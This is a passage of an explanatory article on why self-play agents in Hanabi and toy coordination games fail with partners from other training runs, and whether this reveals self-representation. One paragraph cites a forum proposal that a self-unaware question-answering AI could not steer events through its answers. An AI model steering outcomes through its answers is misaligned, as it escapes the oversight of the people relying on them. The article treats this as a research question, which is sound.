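# Cross-play failures and what they show about self-representation in self-play agents

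## What are self-play, cross-play and conventions?

Self-play is a way of training artificial agents in which a learning program improves by playing a game with or against copies of itself. It has produced programs of superhuman strength in two-player competitive games such as chess, Go and poker. Researchers also use it for cooperative games, where all players share one score. Agents trained this way can play almost perfectly with their own copies but fail with every other partner, including agents from another run of the same program.

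The standard example comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve agents with the same method, varying only the random starting point and some details of the neural network. Each agent scored about 24 when paired with a copy of itself, but pairs of different agents averaged about 2.5. All twelve can evidently play Hanabi, so the failures must come from something that one agent relies on and the other lacks.

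The usual explanation for cross-play failures is that each training run produces private signals that only copies of the agent can read. An agent that succeeds only with partners that behave as it does also seems to hold information about its own behaviour, and so, in some sense, to represent itself. This is a stronger claim, and it could be wrong even if the explanation is right, so the two need separate evidence.

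Whether an agent carries information about itself matters to some AI safety proposals. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a question-answering system would be safe to operate if its world-model contained no concept of "me". To steer events through its answers, a system would need a record of its own actions in its world-model and knowledge of what those actions cause. A critic in the comments agreed that a self-unaware system would probably be safe, but saw no way to tell in advance whether a given system was self-unaware. A behavioural sign of self-knowledge would help, and failure with unfamiliar partners looks like a candidate.

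### The rules of Hanabi

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed Hanabi as a benchmark because it combines pure cooperation with hidden information, and players can communicate only through their moves in the game.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's hand but not their own. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and earns a point for each card it places, up to 25. It starts with eight hint tokens and three life tokens.

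On each turn, a player takes one of three actions. The first is to spend a hint token to name a colour or rank in the partner's hand, pointing out every card that matches. The second is to discard a card, which recovers a hint token. The third is to try to play a card, without necessarily knowing what it is. If the card is the next one its stack needs, it goes on the stack, and completing a stack with a 5 also recovers a hint token. Otherwise, the team loses the card and a life. After a discard or a play, the player draws a replacement. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has taken one more turn after the last card is drawn.

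Suppose Anna and Ben are a few turns into a game. The red 1 and the green 1 are on the table, and the other stacks are empty. Nobody has discarded anything, Ben has not yet received a hint, and five hint tokens remain. Ben's first card is the green 2, which can be played on the green 1, and he holds no other green card. On her turn, Anna uses a token to tell him that his first card is green. Ben now has to decide what to do with the card, knowing only its colour.

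Anna could have used another token later to tell him the rank as well, but tokens are limited. Bard and colleagues calculate that a game allows at most 29 hints: eight from the starting tokens, four from completed stacks (completing the fifth ends the game) and at most 17 from discards. That is too few to identify the colour and rank of all 25 cards the team wants to play, even though one hint can cover several cards. Good teams therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal content.

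Papers differ in how they score a team that loses all its lives. Bard and colleagues follow the published rules, which give it zero. Much of the earlier research counts the cards the team had placed before the third mistake, as Hu and colleagues did in their Other-Play experiments with human partners. A pair that places twelve cards and then loses its last life scores 12 in one paper and 0 in another. This makes little difference when agents play with their own copies, since they rarely misread each other, but it can matter a great deal when partners haven't trained together. Anyone comparing scores across papers has to check which rule applied.

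### Training with copies, testing with strangers

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has seen and done so far. In current work it is usually a neural network that takes this history as input and returns a probability for each possible action. A team's *joint policy* consists of the policies of all its players. Random numbers set the network's initial state and affect which games it sees during training. The *seed* is the random starting point that distinguishes one run of a training method from another.

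Cooperative self-play adjusts the joint policy to raise the team's expected score. Often a single network controls both players. For example, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) gave all players the same network weights in *Off-Belief Learning*, a paper about a different training method for Hanabi. Bard and colleagues also shared weights, and in one of their methods they gave the network a label for its seat so that the two players could specialise a little. The term "self-play" covers training with an exact copy and training with a partner that trains alongside. Even exact copies often act differently in Hanabi, because each sees cards that the other cannot.

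*Cross-play* puts together agents from separate training runs. Hu and colleagues introduced it in the Other-Play paper as a cheap test: if two runs of the same method cannot cooperate, there is little hope that either agent will cooperate with a product of another method, let alone with a person. Since one player has to move first, a pair of agents can sit down in two ways, and the score of the pair is the mean of both. Write J(x, y) for the expected score when policy x takes the first seat and policy y the second. For two joint policies A and B, each with a first-seat part and a second-seat part, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score as

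XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

With more than two runs, the scores go into a matrix. The row shows which run supplied the first player, and the column shows which run supplied the second. The numbers below are invented.

| | A second | B second | C second |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A first** | 24.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| **B first** | 4.0 | 23.5 | 1.0 |
| **C first** | 13.0 | 2.0 | 24.5 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, whose mean is (24.0 + 23.5 + 24.5) / 3 = 24.0. The other six entries are cross-play scores, and their mean is (2.0 + 11.0 + 4.0 + 1.0 + 13.0 + 2.0) / 6 = 5.5. The *cross-play gap* is the difference between the two means, here 18.5 points.

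No pair in the table scores close to the cross-play average of 5.5. A and C reach 12 together, half of what each reaches in self-play, while B gets 3 with A and 1.5 with C. Real matrices can look like this too. Wolski and colleagues observed that cross-play scores tend to fall into clusters, so a handful of seeds may miss some of them. A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores is informative only when the self-play score is high, because agents that play badly with everyone also have a small gap. Among the methods that Hu and colleagues tried before settling on Other-Play, one produced agents that scored 1.04 in self-play and 1.06 in cross-play.

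*Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating well with a new partner at the first meeting, with no time to adapt. Its aim is to close the gap while keeping the score high. Hu and colleagues framed it as a problem for designers. Suppose several firms build self-driving cars that will meet in traffic situations nobody foresaw. The firms can agree beforehand on a training method but not on the behaviour it produces, and they must decide which method to use. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, restate the test as a procedure. Each party trains a full team with the agreed method and keeps only one player, and these players then play a single game together.

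This test is stricter than the one Bard and colleagues suggested for Hanabi, which let an agent first study ten games that its future teammates had played among themselves. It is more lenient in one respect, because the partner has also trained to play with unfamiliar partners. In practice, researchers usually run one program with several random seeds and treat the resulting agents as strangers, rather than having independent teams write the same method from scratch. Wolski and colleagues checked this shortcut for Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative game, by varying details of the program, and found no meaningful difference.

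### Conventions

Treutlein and colleagues give a simple case of cross-play failure. Two robots that meet head-on can avoid a collision if both swerve to their right or both to their left. Self-play teaches each pair one of these habits at random. Robots from the same training run always avoid each other, but robots from separate runs crash half the time. They crash even though both habits are equally good and each robot acts correctly by the standard of its own training.

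The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), analysed situations of this kind, which he called coordination problems. In one of his examples, drivers on a winding two-lane road care little which side they drive on, as long as everyone drives on the same side. By his first, rough definition, a regularity in how a population behaves in such a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone prefers to conform if the others do. Driving on the right in the United States meets all three conditions. Police enforce it, but Lewis thought that this made no important difference, because a driver who expected everyone else to drive on the left would do so too, even with police there.

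His final definition adds two requirements. First, there must be an alternative regularity that would have worked if people had generally followed it, as driving on the left does in Britain. This reflects the idea that conventions are arbitrary. Second, all the conditions must be common knowledge, so that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

The definition fits a trained network only in part. The network conforms to a regularity, and another regularity would have worked as well. It is far from obvious whether the network expects anything of its partner or knows anything about what its partner knows. Lewis's critics had similar doubts about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts that Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society that believes its language is the only possible one. Burge argued that the language is still conventional,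 because the arbitrariness lies in the situation and its history, and the speakers need not be aware of it.

Research on self-play needs only this thinner notion of a convention, a regularity that solves a coordination problem and could equally well have been different. Bard and colleagues say explicitly that they use the word as a convenient abstraction when describing a learned policy, since their agents learn a policy without encoding conventions as such. This matters for self-representation because a convention in Lewis's full sense includes expectations about others who behave as one does oneself. Anyone who finds a convention in a network and concludes that the network has such expectations is drawing that conclusion from the definition of the word rather than from evidence about the network.

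### What a hint guarantees and what it conveys

Ben learned from Anna's hint that his first card is green. This is *grounded information* because the rules guarantee it, whatever policy Anna follows. The hint may also have meant that he should play the card, but only if the two share that convention. Hu and colleagues draw this distinction in *Off-Belief Learning* with nearly the same example, in which players name a colour only when the card can be played, so "green" comes to mean "playable".

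The difference shows up in Ben's *belief*, the probabilities he assigns to what he cannot see. By Bayes' rule,

P(card | hint) ∝ P(card) × P(hint | card)

The first factor on the right comes from counting cards. Suppose Ben sees one green card on the table and none in Anna's hand. Nine remain that could be his: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. The second factor is the probability that Anna would give this hint if he held a particular card. It depends entirely on her policy.

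If she gives the hint equally often whatever the card's rank, the second factor cancels and Ben keeps the grounded belief. His card is the green 2 with probability 2/9, so playing it would be reckless. If she names a colour only when the card is playable, the probability is 1 and he should play it at once. If she uses colour hints to protect cards that the team cannot replace, she gives this hint only for the green 5, and the probability is 0.

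Players can reasonably infer more from a hint than its grounded information. Bard and colleagues note that human beginners, in their first game, will confidently play a card they know only in part, because they see little other reason for the partner to have pointed it out. The rules do not guarantee this inference, but players can make it without prior agreement if they assume the partner wants to help. Other signals have arbitrary meanings. In the Other-Play paper, Hu and colleagues describe an agent that named one particular colour to make its partner discard the first card, while the agent it was paired with took the same hint as an instruction to play the second.

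Suppose two trained agents from different runs take Anna's and Ben's places. Anna's agent learned to use a colour hint to mean "keep", while Ben's learned that it means "play". Anna's agent names the colour of the green 5 to save it, but Ben's agent plays the card, so the team loses a life and the only green 5 in the deck. Ben's agent counted the cards correctly but got the second factor, P(hint | card), wrong, because training had fitted it to the only partner the agent had. When one network fills both seats, that partner's policy is the agent's own.

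## How badly do self-play agents score with unfamiliar partners?

One misread hint makes Anna's and Ben's agents lose a life and a card. Bard and colleagues reported in 2019 that agents can lose nearly all their points this way over a whole game. Later experiments found gaps between self-play and cross-play scores ranging from almost nothing to more than 20 points, depending on how the agents had trained.

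### The first results

Bard and colleagues trained agents with two methods, actor-critic and Rainbow. In the actor-critic method, a network learns both to choose moves and to estimate the score they will lead to. This network had a memory of earlier turns and trained for 20 billion moves. Rainbow estimates the value of each possible move and picks the move with the highest estimate. Its network received only the current position and the last move, and it trained for only 100 million moves. The best actor-critic agent averaged 22.73 points in two-player games with a copy of itself, and the best Rainbow agent averaged 20.64.

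To test unfamiliar pairs, the researchers ran the actor-critic method 50 times from separate starting points. About a third of the runs stalled below 15 points. They took the ten best agents, to rule out generally bad play as an explanation, and added the best Rainbow agent. Each pair played 1,000 games. All eleven agents scored 20 or more with their own copies, but scores fell sharply in mixed pairs, and some agents got essentially zero with every other agent. The same happened in four-player games, where one agent joined three copies of another.

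The DeepMind / Google Brain blog post announcing the work, *A Cooperative Benchmark*, reports an average of 2 or 3 points for the re-paired actor-critic agents. A hand-written program that gives hints at random averages 5.1. Because the Hanabi Challenge paper counts a lost game as zero, an average of 2 could come from a team that places two cards in every game or from one that loses nine games in ten and scores 20 in the tenth.

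Bard and colleagues tabulated how often each type of move followed each other type. For one actor-critic agent, a colour hint was followed by a discard of the fourth card between 37% and 45% of the time, whichever colour the hint named, though that discard made up only 10% of moves overall. Another agent used different colours to indicate which card to play. Both conventions are workable, but a player who knows only one will misread the other.

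A hand-written program called SmartBot failed more visibly, crashing in every game when researchers paired it with actor-critic agents. SmartBot works out what its partner must know by assuming that the partner is also running SmartBot, and the agents made moves that its rules treat as impossible. Even with simple repairs, it scored zero. Researchers can read this assumption in SmartBot's code, but if a trained network depends on a similar one, they have to infer it from behaviour or look for it inside the network.

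### Runs that learn the same habits

Unlike the actor-critic agents, Rainbow agents from separate runs learned nearly the same strategy. They gave colour hints a quarter to a third as often as the actor-critic agents, and mostly hinted ranks instead. A rank hint typically meant that the partner's newest card was playable. In the tables for two separate runs, the partner plays its newest card about half the time after a hint that points out the 1s.

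Bard and colleagues suggested two speculative reasons. First, a network that remembers only the last move can carry out far fewer strategies. Second, Rainbow loses practically every game early in training, when it makes many random moves, so every run may learn that all moves are worth about zero and in effect continue from the same starting point.

Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) measured this similarity in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*. They trained five Rainbow agents, which scored between 17.8 and 19.2 with their own copies and between 18.3 and 19.3 with each other. Two of the agents scored lower with their own copies than with any of the other four.

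The Rainbow agents have no cross-play gap by the usual test. But Canaan and colleagues also paired them with seven hand-written programs that follow simple rules, such as playing a card only when it is certain or likely to be playable. Two of the programs play badly with everyone. The other five score between 11.8 and 17.2 with one another, but only between 2.4 and 8.9 with the Rainbow agents.

The experiment did not establish which habits caused these failures, but it shows a limit of the cross-play gap, which measures how much training runs differ from one another. If every run learns the same habits, an agent can depend heavily on habits it shares with its copies and still show no gap. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that an agent does not use information about its own policy.

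### Near-perfect agents that cannot play together

Better training methods soon raised self-play scores. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) introduced one such method, SAD. During training, agents make some random moves to explore, which makes it harder for a partner to learn what their moves mean. SAD therefore also shows the partner the move the agent would have made without exploring.

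In the Other-Play paper, Hu and colleagues trained twelve models with SAD, using three seeds for each of four network designs. The designs had one or two ordinary layers before the memory layers, with or without a shortcut around the memory layers. Every pair of models played 10,000 games. The models averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. The failure was general, since leaving out the worst model raised the cross-play average only to 3.02.

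To see what went wrong, the researchers had individual agents play 1,000 games with copies of themselves and recorded how the partner responded to each type of move. In the resulting matrix, each row is a move, each column is a response, and each entry is the percentage of times that response followed that move. The matrix for the SAD agent with the best cross-play average differed greatly from the matrix for the partner it scored worst with. The comparison showed the clash described earlier, in which one agent's hint for "discard your first card" was its partner's hint for "play your second".

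If the first agent gives this hint because its partner's first card is worthless, the partner plays its second card, which the hint may have revealed nothing useful about. The team then probably loses a life, and three wrong plays end the game. If the partner gives the hint because the first agent's second card is playable, the first agent keeps that card and discards its first, which the team may need. In both cases, the agent receiving the hint responds exactly as it would to its own copy.

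The matrices average over all situations in a game, so they don't show responses that depend on the state of the table. The researchers also chose the pair because it scored badly. The comparison shows that the agents had incompatible signals, but not how many of the lost points were due to those signals.

### What changes the size of the gap

Hu and Foerster had proposed a variant of SAD in which the network also predicts whether each card in its own hand is playable, discardable or of unknown status. Training penalizes errors on this auxiliary task as well as errors in estimating the value of moves. When Hu and colleagues trained twelve models this way, the self-play score barely changed, at 24.09, but the cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 17.65.

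One model accounts for about half of the gap that remained. Twelve models form 132 ordered pairs. Without the worst model there are 110, and their average is 21.09. The 22 pairs that include the worst model must then average

(132 × 17.65 − 110 × 21.09) / 22 ≈ 0.45

Eleven of the twelve agents cooperated fairly well with one another. The twelfth scored almost nothing with any of them, although it did as well with a copy of itself as they did with theirs.

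Hu and colleagues' explanation is that the auxiliary task encourages agents to act on grounded information and confident predictions. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. An agent can also use a hint's conventional meaning to predict whether a card is playable, so the task does not force it to rely on what the rules guarantee.

They found another mild case when they needed a self-play agent for a test with human players. They chose one of Hu and Foerster's published models for its high cross-play scores. It averaged 23.99 with its own copy and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed. Because they selected it for its cross-play, its score probably overstates how well the method usually does. Even so, an agent with a nearly perfect self-play score can lose just three points when paired with separately trained agents from the same program.

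Agents with incompatible conventions can still score well together if they rarely use those conventions. Hu and colleagues trained two separate populations of four agents, whose members practised with one another. Agents from different populations averaged about 20 points together, although their colour hints followed very different conventions. They seldom gave colour hints, so the disagreement rarely did any harm.

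The number of players can matter even more. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that changing one training setting nearly closes the gap in two-player Hanabi. With a low value of that setting, the same method produced these averages:

| Players | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
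| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |

In cross-play, each agent on a team came from a different training run, so no two agents in a five-player team had trained together. Self-play scores hardly vary from row to row in the table and don't indicate that scores collapse in cross-play.

### How good a measure is cross-play between seeds?

Hu and colleagues argued for cross-play as an easy test of how agents will play with other partners. Failure between runs is a bad sign for such play, but Rainbow's results with the hand-written programs show that success between runs does not reliably carry over to other partners.

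A few seeds can give a misleading picture even of agreement between runs, because cross-play scores can form clusters, as Wolski and colleagues observed. If a method's runs settle on one of two incompatible conventions with equal probability, three runs will all end up with the same one a quarter of the time, and the method will then appear to have no gap. With eight runs, this happens in only one experiment out of 128. Rarer conventions are harder to detect. If one run in ten adopts a different convention, a sample of eight will miss it 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

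The usual error margins understate this uncertainty. Researchers normally pair every agent with every other and treat the scores as independent measurements. Forkel and colleagues point out that this gives a sound average but too small a standard error, because each agent appears in many pairs. With twelve agents, for example, the 132 scores come from only twelve independent draws.

The SAD models with the auxiliary task have a published cross-play score of 17.65, with a margin of 0.69. This average depends heavily on the number of outliers among the twelve runs. There was one, but the average would have been about 21 with none and about 14.5 with two equally bad ones.

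Forkel and colleagues recommend using each agent in only one pairing, which keeps the scores independent but requires more training runs. They did not follow this advice for the Hanabi averages in the table above, partly because a single run took more than 40 hours.

In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues tested whether seeds can stand in for separately written programs. They used Yokai, a game in which players rearrange face-down cards until each colour forms one connected group. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) describes the version for AI agents. A winning team earns 5 points for each hint card it never turned over and 2 for each it turned over but did not use. It gains a point for each hint card it placed correctly and loses a point for each it placed wrongly. Players can end the game early to save hint cards, but they lose if the colours are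 not yet grouped. Scores near 5 in Yokai are therefore not comparable to scores on Hanabi's 25-point scale.

Wolski and colleagues built 22 implementations of Other-Play, a method designed to stop agents from settling on arbitrary conventions. These differed in details such as network type, number of layers and whether the learning rate fell during training. The researchers trained each one with eight seeds, producing 176 policies. They discarded 11 implementations that averaged below 5 points in self-play, because they could learn little about coordination from incompetent agents.

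Among the eleven they kept, cross-play scores averaged 4.89 within an implementation (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 across implementations (4.75 to 4.94). Changing the code as well as the seed made no detectable further difference, although the intervals allow for one of a few tenths of a point.

This supports the usual practice, but the test covered only one game, one underlying learning algorithm and one coordination method, Other-Play. The choice of method may matter most. If Other-Play succeeds in removing arbitrary choices, code changes have fewer such choices to affect, so plain self-play could be more sensitive to code changes. All the variants also came from one team, and independent teams might interpret the description of Other-Play differently.

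The experiment also shows that results from only a few seeds can be misleading. In one implementation, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker agents, and someone who had trained only those three would have blamed the implementation.

Results from one game may not hold in another. Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested three methods, including Other-Play, that achieve nearly perfect cross-play between seeds in Hanabi. In Yokai, all three scored lower in cross-play than in self-play, and the methods that did best in Hanabi were no longer the best.

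## Why does self-play settle on conventions that other agents do not share?

With policy π¹ in the first seat and π² in the second, the goal of cooperative self-play is

π* = arg max J(π¹, π²)

where J is again the expected score. Several joint policies may reach the maximum, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one of them. Nor does it contain a term for what happens when π¹ meets a π² from another run. As Treutlein and colleagues put it, a self-play algorithm will in general learn any one of the best joint policies at random.

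In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this randomness is harmless because all optimal policies are interchangeable. An optimal chess player from one training run does as well against an optimal player from another run as it does against a copy of itself. In cooperative games, optimal policies are not always interchangeable.

### Equally good answers

Many of the ties come from symmetries. A *symmetry* is a relabelling of a game's states, observations and actions that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, one can swap red and blue throughout the deck, the hints and the stacks, and the game stays the same. Let φ be such a relabelling, and let φ(π) be the policy that does under the new names what π does under the old ones. Then

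J(φ(π¹), φ(π²)) = J(π¹, π²)

because the relabelled team plays the same games with different names. If π is a best joint policy, φ(π) is one too. But the equation requires both players to use the same relabelling. Two separate runs may supply π¹ and φ(π²), and nothing keeps the score of that pair high. Five colours have 5! = 120 possible arrangements, so a Hanabi convention that gives each colour its own meaning comes in 120 equally good versions.

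In the Other-Play paper, Hu and colleagues reduce the problem to a game with ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without communicating. Nine of the levers have a payoff of 1.0 and the tenth has a payoff of 0.9, but the players get nothing unless they pull the same one. Nine joint policies therefore reach the maximum, one for each lever with a payoff of 1.0.

Suppose that early in training both players pull all ten levers equally often. Each of the nine levers that pay 1.0 for a match is then worth 0.1 on average, and the tenth, which pays 0.9, is worth 0.09. If chance raises one player's probability of pulling one of those nine to 0.12, that lever becomes worth 0.12 to the other player, more than any alternative. The other player learns to pull it more often, which makes it more valuable to the first player. Eventually both pull it every time, and neither can gain by switching alone.

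Hu and colleagues ran self-play on this game with 30 seeds. The agents earned the full 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Two such agents pull the same lever with probability 1/9, so their expected payoff is 0.11. They would do better if both pulled the 0.9 lever, the only one with a unique payoff, which Other-Play selects. Self-play does not select it, because a team of copies would earn 0.1 less than with any other lever.

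A mismatch can also do harm. Forkel and colleagues describe a game in which two players simultaneously choose one of three actions and share the payoff shown in the table.

| | Partner: action 1 | Partner: action 2 | Partner: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A team gets the best self-play return, 2, if both players always take action 1 or both always take action 2. Two agents from different runs also get 2 together if they learned the same one of these actions, but they get −2 if one learned action 1 and the other action 2. In a large population split evenly between the two actions, the average cross-play return is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0. Action 3 returns 1 with any partner.

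Self-play training nevertheless leads away from action 3. If a team always plays action 3 and each player then starts switching to action 1 with a small probability ε, their expected return rises from 1 to 1 + ε², because they earn an extra point when both switch and lose nothing when only one does. The same holds for action 2, so the team drifts toward one or the other at random.

### How a chance bias becomes a code

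The conventions that fail in Hanabi give meanings to moves, whereas levers carry no information. In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues analysed the simplest case of signals acquiring meaning. A sender sees whether the state is 1 or 2 and sends signal A or B. A receiver sees only the signal and guesses the state. Both win if the guess is right.

The players learn by drawing balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each state, containing balls marked A and B, and the receiver has one urn for each signal, containing balls marked 1 and 2. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. To move, a player draws a ball from the urn for the current state or signal, then puts it back. After a win, each player adds another ball of the kind it drew to that urn. After a loss, the urns don't change.

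At first the signals mean nothing, and the team wins half the time. Suppose that in the first round the state is 2, the sender happens to draw A, and the receiver happens to draw 2. They win and add their balls. From now on the sender signals A in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the receiver answers A with 2 with probability 2/3. The chances of winning in the next round are:

| State | Win using signal A | Win using signal B |
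|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| **2** | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 |

After one lucky round, signal A is more likely than B to win in state 2. B is now more likely than A to win in state 1, although nobody has used B yet, because the receiver tends to read A as state 2. The team's overall chance of winning has risen only from 0.5 to 37/72, or about 0.51, but further wins will tend to add balls that favor the same code.

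Argiento and colleagues proved that the share of rounds won approaches 1 with certainty. The players settle on "A means 1, B means 2" with probability 1/2 and on the opposite code with probability 1/2. The game also has equilibria in which the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal, and neither can gain by changing alone. Learning does not come to rest there. Let x₁ₐ be the proportion of the sender's balls that are A balls in the urn for state 1, and define the other three proportions likewise. The quantity

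Q = x₁ₐ x₂ᵦ − x₁ᵦ x₂ₐ

is positive if A leans towards state 1 and negative if it leans towards state 2. Argiento and colleagues showed that the average effect of learning is to push Q further from zero, in whichever direction it already points.

By the end of a run, the receiver's urn for signal A records which answers won after A, and that record is accurate only for a sender who uses A the same way. The receiver would lose nearly every round with a sender from a run that settled on the opposite code.

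The two codes are equally likely because the initial contents favor neither. Other initial contents would make one code more likely, and if every run began with the same strong bias, most runs would end up compatible. Bard and colleagues suggest that all Rainbow runs in effect start from the same point, which would explain those agents' agreement in the same way.

Separately trained agents are less likely to agree by luck when there are more signals. In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) extended the analysis to any number of states and signals. They proved that many different codes can each emerge with positive probability, including imperfect ones in which one signal covers two states while another state has two signals. With n states and n signals, there are n! perfect codes. Two picked at random agree on one state on average, so a sender and a receiver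 from separate runs succeed 1/n of the time, which is no better than guessing.

Hu and colleagues' *Off-Belief Learning* describes a process similar to the urn's, in which self-play conventions form as each agent adapts to its partner's random biases, although no theorem like the one for urns covers agents that learn Hanabi. Conventions can also build on one another. Once a certain hint means "this card is playable", a player who receives it can signal that another move is more urgent by making that move instead. A partner who does not share the convention about the hint will also miss the meaning of ignoring it.

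### The cat-and-dog game

The urn players could communicate only through an arbitrary code. For the off-belief learning paper, Hu and colleagues designed a game in which players can also communicate without a code, but lose points for doing so. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob does not. She can switch a light on, leave it off, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for a reward of 1. If she continues, Bob can guess which pet it is or quit for a reward of 0.5. The team gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one.

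If Alice removes the barrier, Bob only has to name what he sees, and the team scores 10 − 5 = 5 points. Using the light loses no points, so a team with a code for it scores the full 10. If Bob reads the light correctly with probability p, his expected score is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, which exceeds 5 only when p is above 0.75. Players without a code should therefore remove the barrier. The self-play agents still ended up using the light, presumably because random moves during training gave a code time to form.

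Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents, then had the Alice from each run play with the Bob from every run. About half the pairings scored +10 and the rest scored −10, because "on" had come to mean dog in some runs and cat in others. The average was close to zero, less than the 1 point Alice could have secured by ending the game at once. Agents trained with off-belief learning removed the barrier instead.

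Forkel and colleagues write out the symmetry behind the checkerboard for a version of the game in which removing the barrier takes 3 points off the score. The symmetry swaps "cat" and "dog" in the states, in what the players see and in Bob's guesses, but leaves the light unchanged. Applying it to both players turns one code into the other and keeps the score at 10, but applying it only to Bob changes the score to −10.

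Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, found both scattered codes and a two-way split in a larger game. A hinter and a guesser each hold five cards, which both can see, and every card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. The hinter learns which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one of its own cards as a clue. With a standard feed-forward network, agents found the target 85% of the time with their training partners but only 27% of the time with agents from other runs, about the same as random play (28%). When the researchers averaged the behaviour of 20 trained pairs, the card shown was almost unrelated to the card guessed, because each pair had its own code and averaging cancelled the codes out.

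A different network design produced only two strategies. This network takes the features of a possible move and the visible cards as input, and can compare them directly. Depending on the seed, the hinter learned to show either the card most similar to the target or the card least similar to it. Agents cooperated almost as well with strangers that used the same strategy as with their training partners, but agents with opposite strategies scored close to zero together, well below chance. Only the similarity strategy suits people. Guessers trained on it scored 0.77 with human hinters, about the same as human guessers.

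### Beliefs depend on an assumed policy

Bob's wrong guesses in the cat-and-dog game have the same source as the misread hint in Hanabi: he interprets the light by the policy of a different Alice. This dependence on an assumed policy can be stated for any game with hidden information. Write τ for the full history of a game, hidden cards included, and τⁱ for the part of it that player i has observed. The player's belief is

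B(τ | τⁱ) = P(τ | τⁱ, π)

where π is the joint policy that produced the moves. Without π, the expression on the right has no definite value. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues point out that the same holds for the value of a position. The expected score from a fully specified state is well defined once one says how the players will continue. The expected score from one player's observations also depends on how they played before, since this determines which states are likely. Two players can therefore see exactly the same moves, calculate correctly, and hold different beliefs because they have different partners.

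A small example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a card is playable with probability 0.3 before any hint. The agent's own policy hints at playable cards with probability 0.9 and at other cards with probability 0.1. If the partner has the same policy, then after a hint

P(playable | hint) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

Now let the partner have the reverse habit, hinting at playable cards with probability 0.1 and at others with probability 0.9, perhaps as a warning. The true figure is

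P(playable | hint) = (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.03 / 0.66 ≈ 0.045

The absence of a hint is just as misleading, as the same calculation shows:

| Partner's habit | Playable, after a hint | Playable, after no hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Same as the agent's** | 0.79 | 0.045 |
| **Reverse** | 0.045 | 0.79 |
| **Either, with equal probability** | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the agent plays every card its partner hints at and holds back the rest, 100 cards produce on average 34 hints when the partner is a copy, and 27 of the 34 plays succeed. With the reverse partner, they produce 66 hints, but only three of the plays succeed, and the agent holds back 27 playable cards. An agent that thought both habits equally likely would learn nothing from a hint beyond its literal content, and would still put the chance that the card is playable at 0.3.

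Self-play supplies the missing π through the games the agent trains on. In *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Foerster write the belief update with the teammate's policy as the likelihood, the factor P(hint | card) in Ben's calculation. They also assume that all agents share network weights, so this policy is again the agent's own. Their agents never compute the update explicitly. A network with memory learns responses that score well, which in self-play are those that suit a copy of the agent. The network's behaviour therefore comes to depend on information about its own policy, although nothing in training marks that policy as the agent's own.

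An earlier Hanabi program, described in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018), did carry out the calculation. Its agents tracked an approximate belief about the cards in every hand, based on what all players could observe. After each move, the program kept the hands with which the acting player would have made that move and dropped the others. This required the player's exact policy at that moment, so all players used the same network and shared random numbers to pick the same policy. The resulting beliefs had 40% less uncertainty than beliefs from grounded information alone, and the agents averaged 24.17 points in the two-player game. If a partner followed a different policy, the same filter could drop the partner's actual hand.

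Shared weights matter for the claim that the policy missing in cross-play is the agent's own. If two separate networks train as a team, each adapts to the other and needs its partner's policy to interpret moves. Its cross-play scores could collapse in the same way even if it used no information about itself. When one network plays both seats, its own policy and its partner's are the same, so we cannot tell from self-play scores which one it has adapted to.

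### Conventions that break no symmetry

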